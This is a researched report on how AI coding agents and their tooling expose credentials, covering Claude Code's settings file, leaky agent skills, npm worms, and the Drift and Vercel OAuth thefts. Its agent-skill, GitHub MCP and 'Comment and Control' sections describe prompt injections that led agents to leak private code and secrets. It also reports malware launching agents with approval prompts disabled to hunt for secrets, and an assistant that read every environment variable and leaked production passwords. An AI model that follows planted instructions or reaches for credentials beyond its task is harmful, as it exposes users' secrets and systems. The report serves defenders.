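About one in 1,500 packages and about one in 13 settings files exposed credentials. These included npm publishing tokens, GitHub personal access tokens, Telegram bot tokens and one complete npm login with username, password and email address. The npm tokens are especially dangerous because a thief could use them to publish altered versions of a package that other people install.

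bdtechtalks, in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, calls the 33 files' contents "live credentials". Lakera's own post doesn't go that far, and its list includes passwords for local test accounts. A maintainer who finds such a file can't fully recall it, because npm keeps old packages and other people's computers may hold copies.

### Apiiro's count on GitHub

In early November 2026, the software security company Apiiro published a much larger study of the same file on public GitHub. Press accounts give its total as 1,122, 1,379 or 2,539 secrets. These figures are consistent if we distinguish the number of files from the number of secrets.

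Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets. Apiiro then searched older versions of the file in Git's history, the `settings.json` files that teams share on purpose, and agent-session transcripts that developers had committed.

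| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Extent | Different secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,122 files | 1,379 |
| Git history only | 509 repositories | 734 |
| Shared settings and agent transcripts | 298 shared settings files, plus transcripts | 426 |
| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

The figures for Git history and shared settings files come from Cornelißen. The 426 is what remains after subtraction. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) correctly reports 1,160 secrets outside the local files, but its figure of 1,122 secrets in the local files is actually the number of files. Those files contain 1,379 secrets, which makes the total 2,539 rather than 2,282.

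Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, but one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. The types of secrets suggest that many were important. Blanco (2026), in *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto*, counts 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service-role keys among the 1,379, so 501 (36%) give direct access to a database. According to Slashdot, the rest included 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. It also reports that one of the worst finds was the owner password of a medical-records database.

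Apiiro's rate of 1.1% is far below Lakera's one in 13. The two companies may have counted different things as credentials, and 33 files is a small number from which to estimate a rate. People who publish packages probably also approve more commands that contain tokens. In Apiiro's data, the amount of use made a large difference. Cornelißen reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those below 500 bytes. Developers who have used the agent longest on a project therefore have the most need to check.

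### How a local file ends up in a public repository

Claude Code does try to keep the file out of Git. When it first writes the file inside a repository, it adds the filename to a list of files that Git ignores everywhere on that computer. It doesn't add the name to the project's own `.gitignore`, which would travel with the code. Cornelißen describes three situations in which the protection fails:

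- The developer turns the folder into a Git repository only after Claude Code has written the file.
- Someone clones the project on another computer, where Git has no such rule.
- Someone has already committed the file. Git then ignores the rule and keeps tracking the file, so the next commit can publish each newly approved command.

The agent itself may also commit the file. Apiiro traced 1,105 of the affected repositories and found that commits listing Claude as co-author had changed the file in 539 of them. Cornelißen reports that Claude Code's commit instructions warn about `.env` and `credentials.json` but not about its own settings file. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file, which is plausible, but a co-author line doesn't show whether the agent or the developer chose which files to commit.

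Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so a better model doesn't solve it. The cause is how Claude Code stores approvals. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code writes the full command to a project file by default.

Secret scanners can miss these leaks because many look for known formats, such as a fixed prefix followed by a random string, and a password after `PGPASSWORD=` can look like an ordinary word. Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two popular scanners, both missed the secrets in 215 of the 1,122 files (19%).

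### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded to the study on Hacker News. In the comment, as quoted by Slashdot, Cherny said that Claude Code has not historically removed secrets from what it saves and that the team is looking into ways to prevent the problem. Cherny added that the file should stay local and that Claude Code makes Git ignore it, "so in this case the files were manually created and checked in". That is hard to accept as a general explanation, because none of the three failures above requires anyone to create the file by hand.

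Cherny recommended scanning for secrets and using auto mode, the default setting, which doesn't depend on a list of approved commands. A reader replied that auto mode still asks about some sensitive commands and can then save them in the same way, to which Cherny answered "good catch". Anthropic plans to prototype a change to make auto mode catch such cases and a basic built-in scan for secrets. As of 8 November it had given no date for either, according to Cornelißen.

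Anthropic had earlier warnings. A user filed a bug report on 11 August 2025, and a bot closed it the following January after 60 days without activity. ironPeak described committing the file by accident and released a free tool that searches GitHub for other cases. *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (Williams, 2026) covered the npm findings in April. A company that uses Claude Code shouldn't wait for the fix before adding the file to every project's `.gitignore`, and it also has to replace any password that has already reached a shared repository.

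### Agent skills

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that lets an agent do a particular job, such as collecting web pages or working with a spreadsheet service. The agent's software puts the instructions into the model's context and runs the scripts, often directly on the user's machine. A script running there can read the developer's environment variables and files without needing separate permission for each one.

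Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills from SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. They took a snapshot of all 170,226 skills on 12 February 2026, drew a random tenth of them, and narrowed that sample in stages:

1. They searched 17,022 skills for words and key formats connected with credentials. They kept those whose instructions seemed to mishandle a credential, or whose code passed one to a function that prints, saves or sends data. This left 3,156 skills.
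2. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, each with a unique marker. Every skill had three ordinary runs and three in which the material it processed contained a hidden instruction to reveal credentials. They flagged 1,427 skills.
3. Three reviewers compared what each flagged skill did with what its description promised. They judged 907 harmless, because a skill that sends an API key to the service it advertises is doing its job.

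That left 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. The reviewers put 437 of them down to carelessness and judged 83 malicious. The careless skills leaked in four ways:

| How the credential escapes | Issues | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script prints it in logs or debugging output | 1,007 | 352 | A Google Workspace skill prints the user's OAuth tokens |
| The author leaves it in the published skill | 249 | 107 | A web-scraping skill contains a working session cookie |
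| The script passes it in a command-line argument or web address | 110 | 77 | Other programs on the machine can read the argument |
| The script leaves it in a temporary, history or cache file | 5 | 5 | A skill for packaging Mac apps writes a private key to a shared temporary folder |

The leaks in the first two rows expose different people's credentials. A key left in the code belongs to the skill's author, and anyone who downloads the skill can copy it. A token that a script prints belongs to the person who runs the skill. Chen and colleagues found authors' keys in published code, but they used fake credentials to demonstrate the token leaks. Their results therefore show that these skills can expose users' tokens, but not how often they have done so.

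Two of the paper's headline percentages need correcting. Printed credentials make up 73.5% of the careless issues, as the body of the paper explains, but only 59% of all 1,708 issues. The paper also reports that 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) leaked during normal execution, but by its own classification only 283 (54%) leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 affected skills leaked in at most one ordinary run and needed a hidden instruction to leak reliably enough to count. They still matter because an unattended agent that reads customers' messages could encounter such an instruction.

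Chen and colleagues also suspect that AI tools spread bad habits, since 72% of the cases with a credential in the code came from projects whose commit messages mention an AI assistant. This evidence has the same weakness as the Claude Code comparison. The paper doesn't give the share of AI-assisted projects among the skills without leaks, and that share could also be high, because people who write skills for agents presumably use agents a lot.

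Scanning the code alone would find only some of the leaks, because 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through a combination of instructions and code. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass a credential to a function that quietly forwards it. The true share of affected skills may be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and didn't follow secrets from one variable to another.

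SkillsMP removed the malicious skills, and authors fixed 91.6% of the cases where they had left a credential in the code. But skills spread as copies of Git repositories, and the copies don't update automatically. More than 50 copies still contained credentials that the original authors had deleted.

The Google Workspace skill is a warning for companies that rely on OAuth, because one line of its debugging code printed both the access token and the refresh token. Normally, when the coding agent calls the tracker through MCP, its client attaches the token to the request, so the model doesn't need to see it. OAuth tokens therefore tend to stay out of shell commands and hand-written configuration, which makes them safer than pasted keys in this respect.

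### What enters the model's context

When a script prints a token, the agent's software captures the output and adds it to the context, the text that the model receives at each step. No stranger has seen the token yet, and the developer was already entitled to see it. The risk depends on where the text goes afterwards.

An agent can also read secrets into its context while trying to help. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

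Suppose the coding agent in the running example did the same and ran `env`, the command that lists every variable in a terminal session. If the developer had exported `DB_PASSWORD`, it would normally travel like this:

1. The agent's software captures the list and adds it to the context.
2. With the next request to the model, the password usually leaves the laptop for a vendor's servers. The software typically sends it again with each later request until it drops that part of the conversation.
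3. The software saves the session on the laptop so that the developer can return to it. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a study of the files that agents leave behind, finds that saved sessions also reveal what the user asked for, which projects they work on and internal file paths.
4. The developer or the agent may copy part of the session into a bug report, a chat message or a repository. The transcripts in Apiiro's count had travelled this far.

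Only the last step makes the password public, but the earlier ones create copies that the database's administrator doesn't know about. The vendor's copy lasts as long as the vendor keeps requests, and anyone who can read those requests can read the password. Telling the agent not to do it again does little, because a new session normally starts without the old conversation. Limiting which environment variables the agent inherits would work better.

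Some products send more than the model's context. In a test described in Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, a researcher put a fake API key and database password in a `.env` file and recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. The agent uploaded the entire Git repository to cloud storage, with both values readable. A rule that stops an agent's file-reading tool from opening `.env` wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the upload doesn't depend on the model opening the file.

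Developers put secrets into the context as well. In Sonar's example, someone pastes a failing request into the chat, key included, and asks why it doesn't work. Others write keys into instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which agents read at the start of every session, so the keys enter the context whether or not the task needs them. Radware's *The New .env* found live keys in public copies of these files. One recurring note explains how to fix an "API key invalid" error by replacing the placeholder, and it includes the real key.

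### When the agent publishes its own work

Agents increasingly report on their work when they finish a job, and those reports can expose information that nobody meant to share. Glow's *PixelLeak* (2026) examined agents that summarise a code change, attach screenshots and submit the result for review. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations publicly available on GitHub. Glow says some of the exposed material included secrets and live administrator access. A scanner that searches text for key formats would probably miss a key in a screenshot.

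Secrets can also leak through the issue tracker. About 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian analysed began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, often because someone was sharing a credential to solve an urgent problem. If the coding agent adds debugging output containing the connection string to the bug report about wrong invoice totals, the database password is visible to everyone who can open the report and to every other agent that the company has connected to the tracker.

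## How agent credentials have been stolen under each arrangement

In the cases below, attackers went looking for credentials. Most wanted any credential they could sell or use, whether or not it belonged to an agent. But they also took agents' keys and searched agents' configuration files, and in one attack the malware ran the victims' own agents. The table compares how the attackers got in, what they could reach, what limits scope or expiry imposed, and what ended their access.

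| Case | Way in | Within reach | What scope or expiry limited | What ended the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nx packages**, August 2025 | Malware in a software package | Variables and tokens on each machine | Very little | GitHub revoked its own tokens; victims had to cancel the rest |
| **Shai-Hulud worm**, from September 2025 | Malware that spreads from package to package | Secrets on laptops and build machines, later also in cloud vaults | Short-lived tokens soon expired; many npm tokens didn't | Each victim had to revoke separately |
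| **Claude Code flaw**, fixed December 2025 | Settings in an untrusted repository | The developer's Anthropic API key | The key reached only its own workspace | Anthropic's fix (researchers found the flaw; no theft is on record) |
| **Salesloft Drift**, August 2025 | OAuth tokens that a vendor held | Customers' Salesforce data and a few mailboxes | Only connected accounts were exposed | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token |
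| **Vercel**, disclosed April 2026 | An OAuth token that a vendor held | An employee's Google account, then customers' variables | Variables marked "sensitive" appear to have stayed safe | Vercel gives no date; customers had to replace exposed values |
| **GitHub MCP**, 2025 | Text in a public issue | Every repository the user could reach | Nothing, because one token covered them all | Nobody stole the token |

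### The Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building and testing large code projects, downloaded from npm millions of times a week. In August 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows and stole the token used to publish Nx to npm. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the attacker then released altered versions of several Nx packages, which ran malware on the computers of people who installed them.

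If the developer in the running example had installed one, the malware would have run with the developer's rights. It copied every environment variable, so it would have taken an exported database password, along with any GitHub and npm tokens. It then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository on the victim's account and uploaded everything there. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the data, but anyone else who noticed the repository could download it.

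GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked. The company treated each repository as a separate machine, but some victims had several repositories because they had run the malware more than once. The total is also only a sample, since Wiz puts the number of users whose secrets became public at more than 1,700.

The most common working secrets were GitHub OAuth credentials, which GitGuardian links to Nx's GitHub application. Approving these credentials on a consent screen, instead of pasting them, did not protect them from the malware.

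The attack became well known because the malware also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, three AI tools that developers run from the terminal. When it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts switched off and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. This produced a list on only 95 of the 366 machines where the malware tried it.

GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused to help. But Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini fewer, so refusals can explain only part of the failure. Other attempts failed because the user had run out of credit or the tool could read only the current project. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware uploaded after these searches. The conventional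 part of the malware, which copied variables and tokens, caused most of the damage.

Expiry dates did little to limit the theft. More than 24 hours after GitHub removed the public repositories, almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked the tokens in bulk, which left about 5% working. GitHub couldn't cancel credentials that other services had issued, and more than 40% of the stolen npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis.

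Most of the affected companies hadn't acted because they didn't know they were affected. The malware created its repositories on developers' personal accounts, which the companies' own logs didn't cover. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they were hearing about it for the first time.

The delay gave the attacker time for a second round. On 28 August the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, containing 82,901 secrets. Of those secrets, 11,168 worked, about ten times as many as in the first round. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts. With the developers' tokens, the attacker exposed secrets that their colleagues had committed to shared code, which would have been impossible with a token that could only read one repository.

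### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The Nx attacker had to publish each altered package. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared three weeks later, publishes altered packages automatically. When it finds an npm publishing token on an infected machine, it adds a copy of itself to the packages that token can publish, and people who install those packages may be infected too.

The first wave, on 15 September 2025, affected about 150 packages, according to GitGuardian. A second began on 24 November and had reached 754 packages two days later. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) traces the start of the second wave to another badly configured GitHub workflow, which outsiders could trigger by proposing a change to the code.

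GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the data from the November wave and confirmed that 3,760 still worked. These included 581 GitHub personal access tokens, 386 GitHub OAuth tokens and 104 fine-grained tokens. GitHub credentials are over-represented because the worm needed one to upload what it stole. If a machine had no GitHub token, the worm used one stolen from an earlier victim, so a company's secrets could appear under another victim's account, where the company had no reason to look.

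Many of these credentials were on build runners, the computers that automatically test and package code, rather than on laptops. GitGuardian later analyzed 6,943 infected machines and classed 59% as build runners. Wiz used a different method and attributed 23% of infections to developers' machines. An agent that runs in a build system is exposed to the same theft, and a company that protects only its laptops would have missed most of these infections.

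The November data are also the best available evidence of how much expiry dates help. The worm saved up to 400,000 distinct strings that looked like secrets, and its scanner verified about 10,000 of them (2.5%). More than half of the verified secrets were short-lived signed tokens. By 1 December, a week after the attack began, only 25 of those tokens still worked, while more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens did. Short lifetimes made the stolen data less useful to anyone who found it later. They protect less well against the worm itself, which can use a token within seconds of finding it.

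Later versions targeted AI tools more. In February 2026, a similar worm in at least 19 npm packages added rogue MCP servers to the settings of AI coding assistants and collected API keys for nine model providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*.

In May, a group called TeamPCP launched a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud without first stealing a publishing token. According to Akamai, the attackers exploited a workflow flaw at TanStack, a maker of web-development libraries, to run their code inside the project's normal release process. The code took temporary tokens from the build runner's memory and exchanged them for permission to publish. If a company replaces permanent publishing tokens with temporary ones, attackers can no longer steal a permanent token from its disks, but malware inside the release process can still obtain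 new temporary tokens as needed.

ChainDrop, the largest successor so far, began on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. They released an altered version of the library through the project's own workflow, so it carried a valid signed record of its origin, and a user who checked that record would have found nothing wrong.

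GitGuardian (2026) found that ChainDrop's malware searched 469 places for secrets, up from 189 in the version that TeamPCP had published in May. The additions included configuration files for Cursor, Codex, Gemini and several other AI agents. If the malware has administrator rights on a Linux machine, it also searches every other user's files.

Microsoft found that ChainDrop uses the credentials it steals to log in to cloud accounts and secret vaults and retrieve whatever else those credentials give access to. The November worm had a component for this too, but a programming error apparently stopped it from collecting anything. Putting the database password in a vault therefore helps less if the laptop also holds a login that can open the vault.

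Token scope limited how ChainDrop spread. Before using an npm token, the malware checks whether the token can publish packages and bypass two-factor authentication. A token that can't do both is useless for spreading the worm, though the thief may still be able to read private packages with it.

Microsoft counted more than 400 packages affected by ChainDrop, while GitGuardian cites reports of more than 800. The two billion in Muncaster's title refers to the packages' normal monthly installs by people and build systems, not to infections. The attackers published their versions over about 15 hours, and since version 12 npm has by default blocked the kind of install script that started the malware. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) found more than 3,800 public repositories of stolen credentials five days later, from all recent variants together, which is probably closer to the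 scale of the thefts.

ChainDrop also uses stolen GitHub tokens to add settings for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code to victims' repositories. These settings can restart the malware when a colleague opens the project, even if nobody reinstalls the package. OX Security traced one infected repository to a listing in the official MCP Registry, a public directory of servers. The listed package was clean, but the linked source code contained the malicious settings. An administrator who scanned only the package before approving the server would have missed them.

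Another variant appeared on 8 October in an npm package called tensorlake and looked for Claude's configuration along with cloud credentials. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that this variant deletes the user's home directory if someone revokes the stolen GitHub token. Microsoft found a similar destructive component in ChainDrop. Revoking a stolen token still ends the thief's access, but if the malware is still running, it can delete the victim's files.

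### Repository settings that could expose an API key

Anyone who can change a repository can change the Claude Code settings that a team shares through it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a study by the security company Check Point, examined what a malicious repository could do to a developer who opened it.

One setting controls where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. The researchers found that Claude Code applied this setting and sent its first requests before the developer answered the prompt asking whether to trust the project. Each request carried the developer's API key in readable form. An attacker who put their own address in a repository's settings could therefore have collected the key even from a developer who opened the project and then decided not to trust it.

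A stolen key would have exposed more than the developer's own work, because an Anthropic API key belongs to a workspace, which a team can share. The researchers showed that one key could read files that colleagues had uploaded with other keys. It could also delete those files and run up charges. It didn't give access to the developer's database or issue tracker, because those have separate credentials.

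Check Point reported two related flaws as well, and Anthropic fixed all three before the study appeared in February 2026.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in a repository's settings ran without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning when the developer opens the project |
| A repository could start its own MCP servers before the developer approved them | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | Servers wait for approval, whatever the repository's settings |
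| A repository could redirect requests that carried the API key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No requests until the developer has accepted the trust prompt |

The study describes tests on the researchers' own accounts, not actual thefts. The fixes leave the decision to the developer, who can still run an attacker's commands by accepting the prompt without checking the repository. About seven months after the last fix, ChainDrop spread infected settings, and OX Security makes the same complaint about them.

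### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a company that makes software for sales teams. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift held the resulting OAuth tokens. An attacker obtained those tokens and used them to export data from many customers' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

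*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, doesn't explain how the attacker got the tokens. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Based on the tokens alone, the requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that the customer had approved to read that data.

The tokens worked only for the accounts that customers had connected. The attacker also took tokens for Drift's email integration and, on 9 August, used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave no access to other mailboxes at the same companies. This limit gave less protection in Salesforce, where one connection could cover an entire company's customers, sales and support cases. Short-lived access tokens didn't help much either, because the attacker had the refresh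 tokens too.

Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers and support staff sometimes paste permanent credentials like these into support cases, where an attacker with an OAuth token could read them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. That cut off the attacker's access through Drift at every customer at once, and no employee had to find a file or change a setting. The revocation didn't cancel any passwords or cloud keys in the exported data.

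It also didn't cover everything connected to Drift. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers without the Salesforce integration weren't affected. But on 28 August, Google confirmed the email thefts, revoked the tokens involved and told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially stolen.

### Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and web applications. Its customers store the credentials those applications need, such as database passwords and API keys, as environment variables on its platform. In 2026 an attacker reached some of those variables through Context.ai, an AI company the customers may never have heard of.

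In June 2025, Context.ai launched an office suite in which AI agents made documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a customer. Context.ai adds that Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. Context.ai has an obvious interest in pointing this out, but Google does let administrators block applications they haven't reviewed.

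Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reports that the intrusion began in about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords and login sessions, infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox. In March, the attacker used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's Amazon cloud account and probably copied the OAuth tokens of Context.ai's users there.

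Context.ai noticed the intrusion that month, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate and told one customer that it had identified as affected. It also shut down the cloud environment and the office suite. But Google would still accept a token the attacker had already copied, and Context.ai didn't realise that the attacker had probably stolen tokens until it heard from Vercel in April.

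According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker used the employee's token to take over their Google Workspace account and then gained access to their Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel hasn't published the details of these steps. Trend Micro suggests the attacker might have used single sign-on, a password found in the employee's mail or files, or another connected tool.

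Inside those systems, the attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted the ones that weren't marked "sensitive". Vercel encrypts ordinary variables in storage but can decrypt them so that customers can read them back. If a variable is marked sensitive, nobody can read it back once it is saved. At the time, customers had to choose this setting for each variable, so a developer who pasted in a database password without changing the setting got the weaker protection.

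Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of customers whose variables the attacker had obtained. A wider search of its logs found a small number of additional affected accounts. The search also found a few accounts with signs of a separate compromise that doesn't seem to have started at Vercel. Vercel hasn't given a figure for any of these groups.

Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket to check its npm packages and found no tampering. Vercel publishes Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, so an altered release could have reached many developers, as Shai-Hulud did.

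Vercel told customers to replace exposed values and warned that deleting a project or account wouldn't stop the passwords stored there from working elsewhere. It also published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so that other companies could check whether their employees had approved it. The theft may have affected hundreds of the application's users across many organisations. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, about six months after disclosing it. According to the bulletin, Vercel is introducing stronger defaults for environment variables and an overview of them for each team.

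Some early accounts got the timeline wrong. Trend Micro originally reported that the attacker had compromised Context.ai's application in June 2024 and stayed for about 22 months. On 21 April 2026 it corrected this to about two months, starting in February 2026, and withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed secrets across the whole platform. There was already reason to doubt the 22-month figure, because Context.ai had launched the office suite only in June 2025.

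It's less clear when the stolen keys began to circulate. One Vercel customer said that OpenAI warned them about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, and that the key had never been stored outside Vercel. If that is right, the key had already leaked by then. But this is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the theft at the time.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspected that AI had helped the attackers, because they moved quickly and understood Vercel's systems well. That is possible, but experienced attackers using ordinary scripts could also move quickly.

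### Misuse without theft

An attacker can exploit a credential without having a copy of it by getting an agent to use it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a new way to authenticate agents, describes a 2025 case involving GitHub's MCP server. Someone put malicious instructions in an issue in a public repository. An agent read the issue and followed the instructions, collecting material from the user's private repositories and publishing it in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code).

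The agent's single token covered every repository the user could reach. GitHub received valid requests from the right client, and the token never left the agent's software. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the private code out of reach. Setting an expiry date or binding the token to a key on the user's machine wouldn't have helped, because the request came from that machine during an ordinary session.

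The tracker in the running example can be misused in the same way through a pasted token or an OAuth grant. Central approval would help only if the administrator set narrower limits than the developer would have chosen.

Hidden instructions can also lead to actual theft. In a 2026 case that Ganesan calls "Comment and Control", an attacker used a crafted pull-request title to take over several coding agents running in build systems. The agents then leaked secrets through GitHub. Those secrets were available to the agents as environment variables, so the attacker could get reusable copies of them.

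### How far each kind of theft spreads

To steal secrets from developers' machines, an attacker has to get malware onto each one. The Nx attack exposed more than 1,700 users this way, and the November worm's data came from nearly 7,000 machines. With a worm, each additional theft takes the attacker almost no extra effort, but someone still has to install the package or open the infected project. The attacker can then take everything the machine's owner has collected there, including credentials for unrelated services.

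The Drift attacker stole tokens that one vendor held for its customers, which may have exposed more than 700 organisations in about ten days. The attacker didn't need to infect any customer's systems, so customers could not have prevented the theft by securing their laptops. At each organisation, the attacker could initially reach only what someone had connected to Drift.

How many credentials an attacker can steal at once depends more on where they are stored than on whether they are static keys or OAuth tokens. The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks took OAuth tokens from local machines along with everything else. At Vercel, the attacker obtained many customers' ordinary passwords and API keys from one hosted store. The attacker had entered Context.ai's store with credentials from one employee's infected computer, so a theft from one machine can lead to a theft from a central store.

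A vendor's grants are easier to cancel together, as the Drift case shows, provided the vendor knows which tokens the thief has. Context.ai didn't know, and its shutdown left at least one dangerous token for someone else to discover. When local credentials are stolen, each issuer can cancel only the ones it issued. GitHub cancelled its own after the Nx attack, but a company that runs its own database has to change the password itself, and can do so only if it knows the password was stolen.

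None of these cases tests enterprise-managed authorization. It became stable only after both OAuth thefts, and the later worms took whatever credentials they found on infected machines. A company's identity provider might have stopped the Vercel employee from connecting an unreviewed application to a work account. Central approval would have helped less against the Drift theft, because the token of a company that had approved Drift would still have been stored with everyone else's.

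## How credentials are rotated and revoked

Deleting a stolen credential from a file doesn't revoke it, and neither does deleting the hosted project that contains it. After its breach, Vercel told customers to rotate their secrets before deleting any projects. Rotating first makes sense because a project's settings may be the only list of the secrets that need replacing.

Revoking a stolen credential cuts off the company's own agents as well as the thief. To keep the agents working, someone has to issue a new credential and deliver it to every program that used the old one.

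| Credential | Who can cancel it | What has to change | What stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access token** | The authorization server, though the MCP server may not notice | Nothing by hand, since the client fetches another | Usually nothing |
| **Refresh token** | The authorization server, often at the developer's request | One grant at the server, then a new login | The agent, until the developer approves it again |
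| **Enterprise-managed grant** | The company's administrator for new tokens, and the service for existing ones | One user record or policy | The employee's agents, as their tokens expire |
| **Personal access token** | The developer who created it, and sometimes an administrator | The token and each place the developer pasted it | Every agent and script that shares it |
| **Shared API key** | Whoever manages the account at the service | The key and every file, build job and application that contains it | All of those programs, including forgotten ones |

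### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a stolen credential. It ends when the credential expires or when the company revokes it, whichever comes first:

```
exposure window = min(remaining lifetime, time to detect + time to revoke)
```

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose malware copies a new access token, a new refresh token and an API key from the developer's laptop, and the company notices three days later. An administrator needs an hour to cancel either token. The key is in eight files, and the team needs six hours to find, change and test each one, so 48 hours pass before it can cancel the old key without breaking anything.

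| Stolen credential | Remaining lifetime | Detection plus revocation | Exposure window | Window if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 1 hour | 73 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Refresh token | 90 days | 73 hours | 73 hours | 90 days |
| API key with no expiry, in eight files | Unlimited | 120 hours | 120 hours | Unlimited |

The access token expires before the company notices the theft, so a faster response wouldn't help. The key never expires, so the thief can use it until the company cancels it. That takes 120 hours, 72 of which pass before the company notices the theft. Cancelling the key at that point would shorten the thief's access by about two days, but all eight programs would stop until someone updated them.

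An expiry date helps most when nobody notices the theft, as was usually the case after the Nx attack. But the formula doesn't account for how much damage a thief does before the token expires. If a thief copies the customer table in five minutes, a token that expires an hour later does little to limit the harm. The thief may also have used the token to create another credential, such as an SSH key, which the company then has to find and revoke.

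### Cancelling an access token

Developers don't normally need to rotate access tokens by hand. Arcade gives 15 minutes as an example lifetime for a token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to answer an expired token with a 401 error. If the client has a refresh token, it can then get a new access token without involving the developer.

Access tokens are harder to cancel early. Many are signed statements that include their own expiry time. The tracker's MCP server can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so it will keep accepting a cancelled token until the token expires.

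The alternative is introspection, in which the MCP server checks with the authorization server whether a token is still active. Checking on every request lets the MCP server reject a cancelled token at once, but it delays each request, and agents can't use the tracker if the authorization server is down. The MCP server can reduce both problems by saving each result for a few minutes, but a cancelled token can then keep working until the saved result expires.

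### Stolen refresh tokens

A refresh token removes most of the benefit of short-lived access tokens if a thief can use it freely. In the example, the thief could get a new access token every hour until the administrator revoked the refresh token after 73 hours. The last access token could work for another hour, for a total of 74 hours of access instead of one.

Security guidance from the IETF, short for Internet Engineering Task Force, therefore requires extra protection for public clients, such as most agents on laptops. An authorization server can issue key-bound refresh tokens. Otherwise, it has to replace the refresh token at every use and watch for anyone who presents an old one. This second method, rotation with reuse detection, would work like this in the running example:

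1. Malware copies refresh token A from the developer's laptop.
2. The thief exchanges A for an access token and a new refresh token, B. The authorization server no longer accepts A but keeps a record of it.
3. Within an hour, the coding agent's own access token expires, and the agent presents A.
4. The server recognises A as a token it has already replaced. It can't tell whether the agent or the thief is presenting it, so it cancels B.
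5. The thief can't get any more access tokens, and the developer has to approve the agent again.

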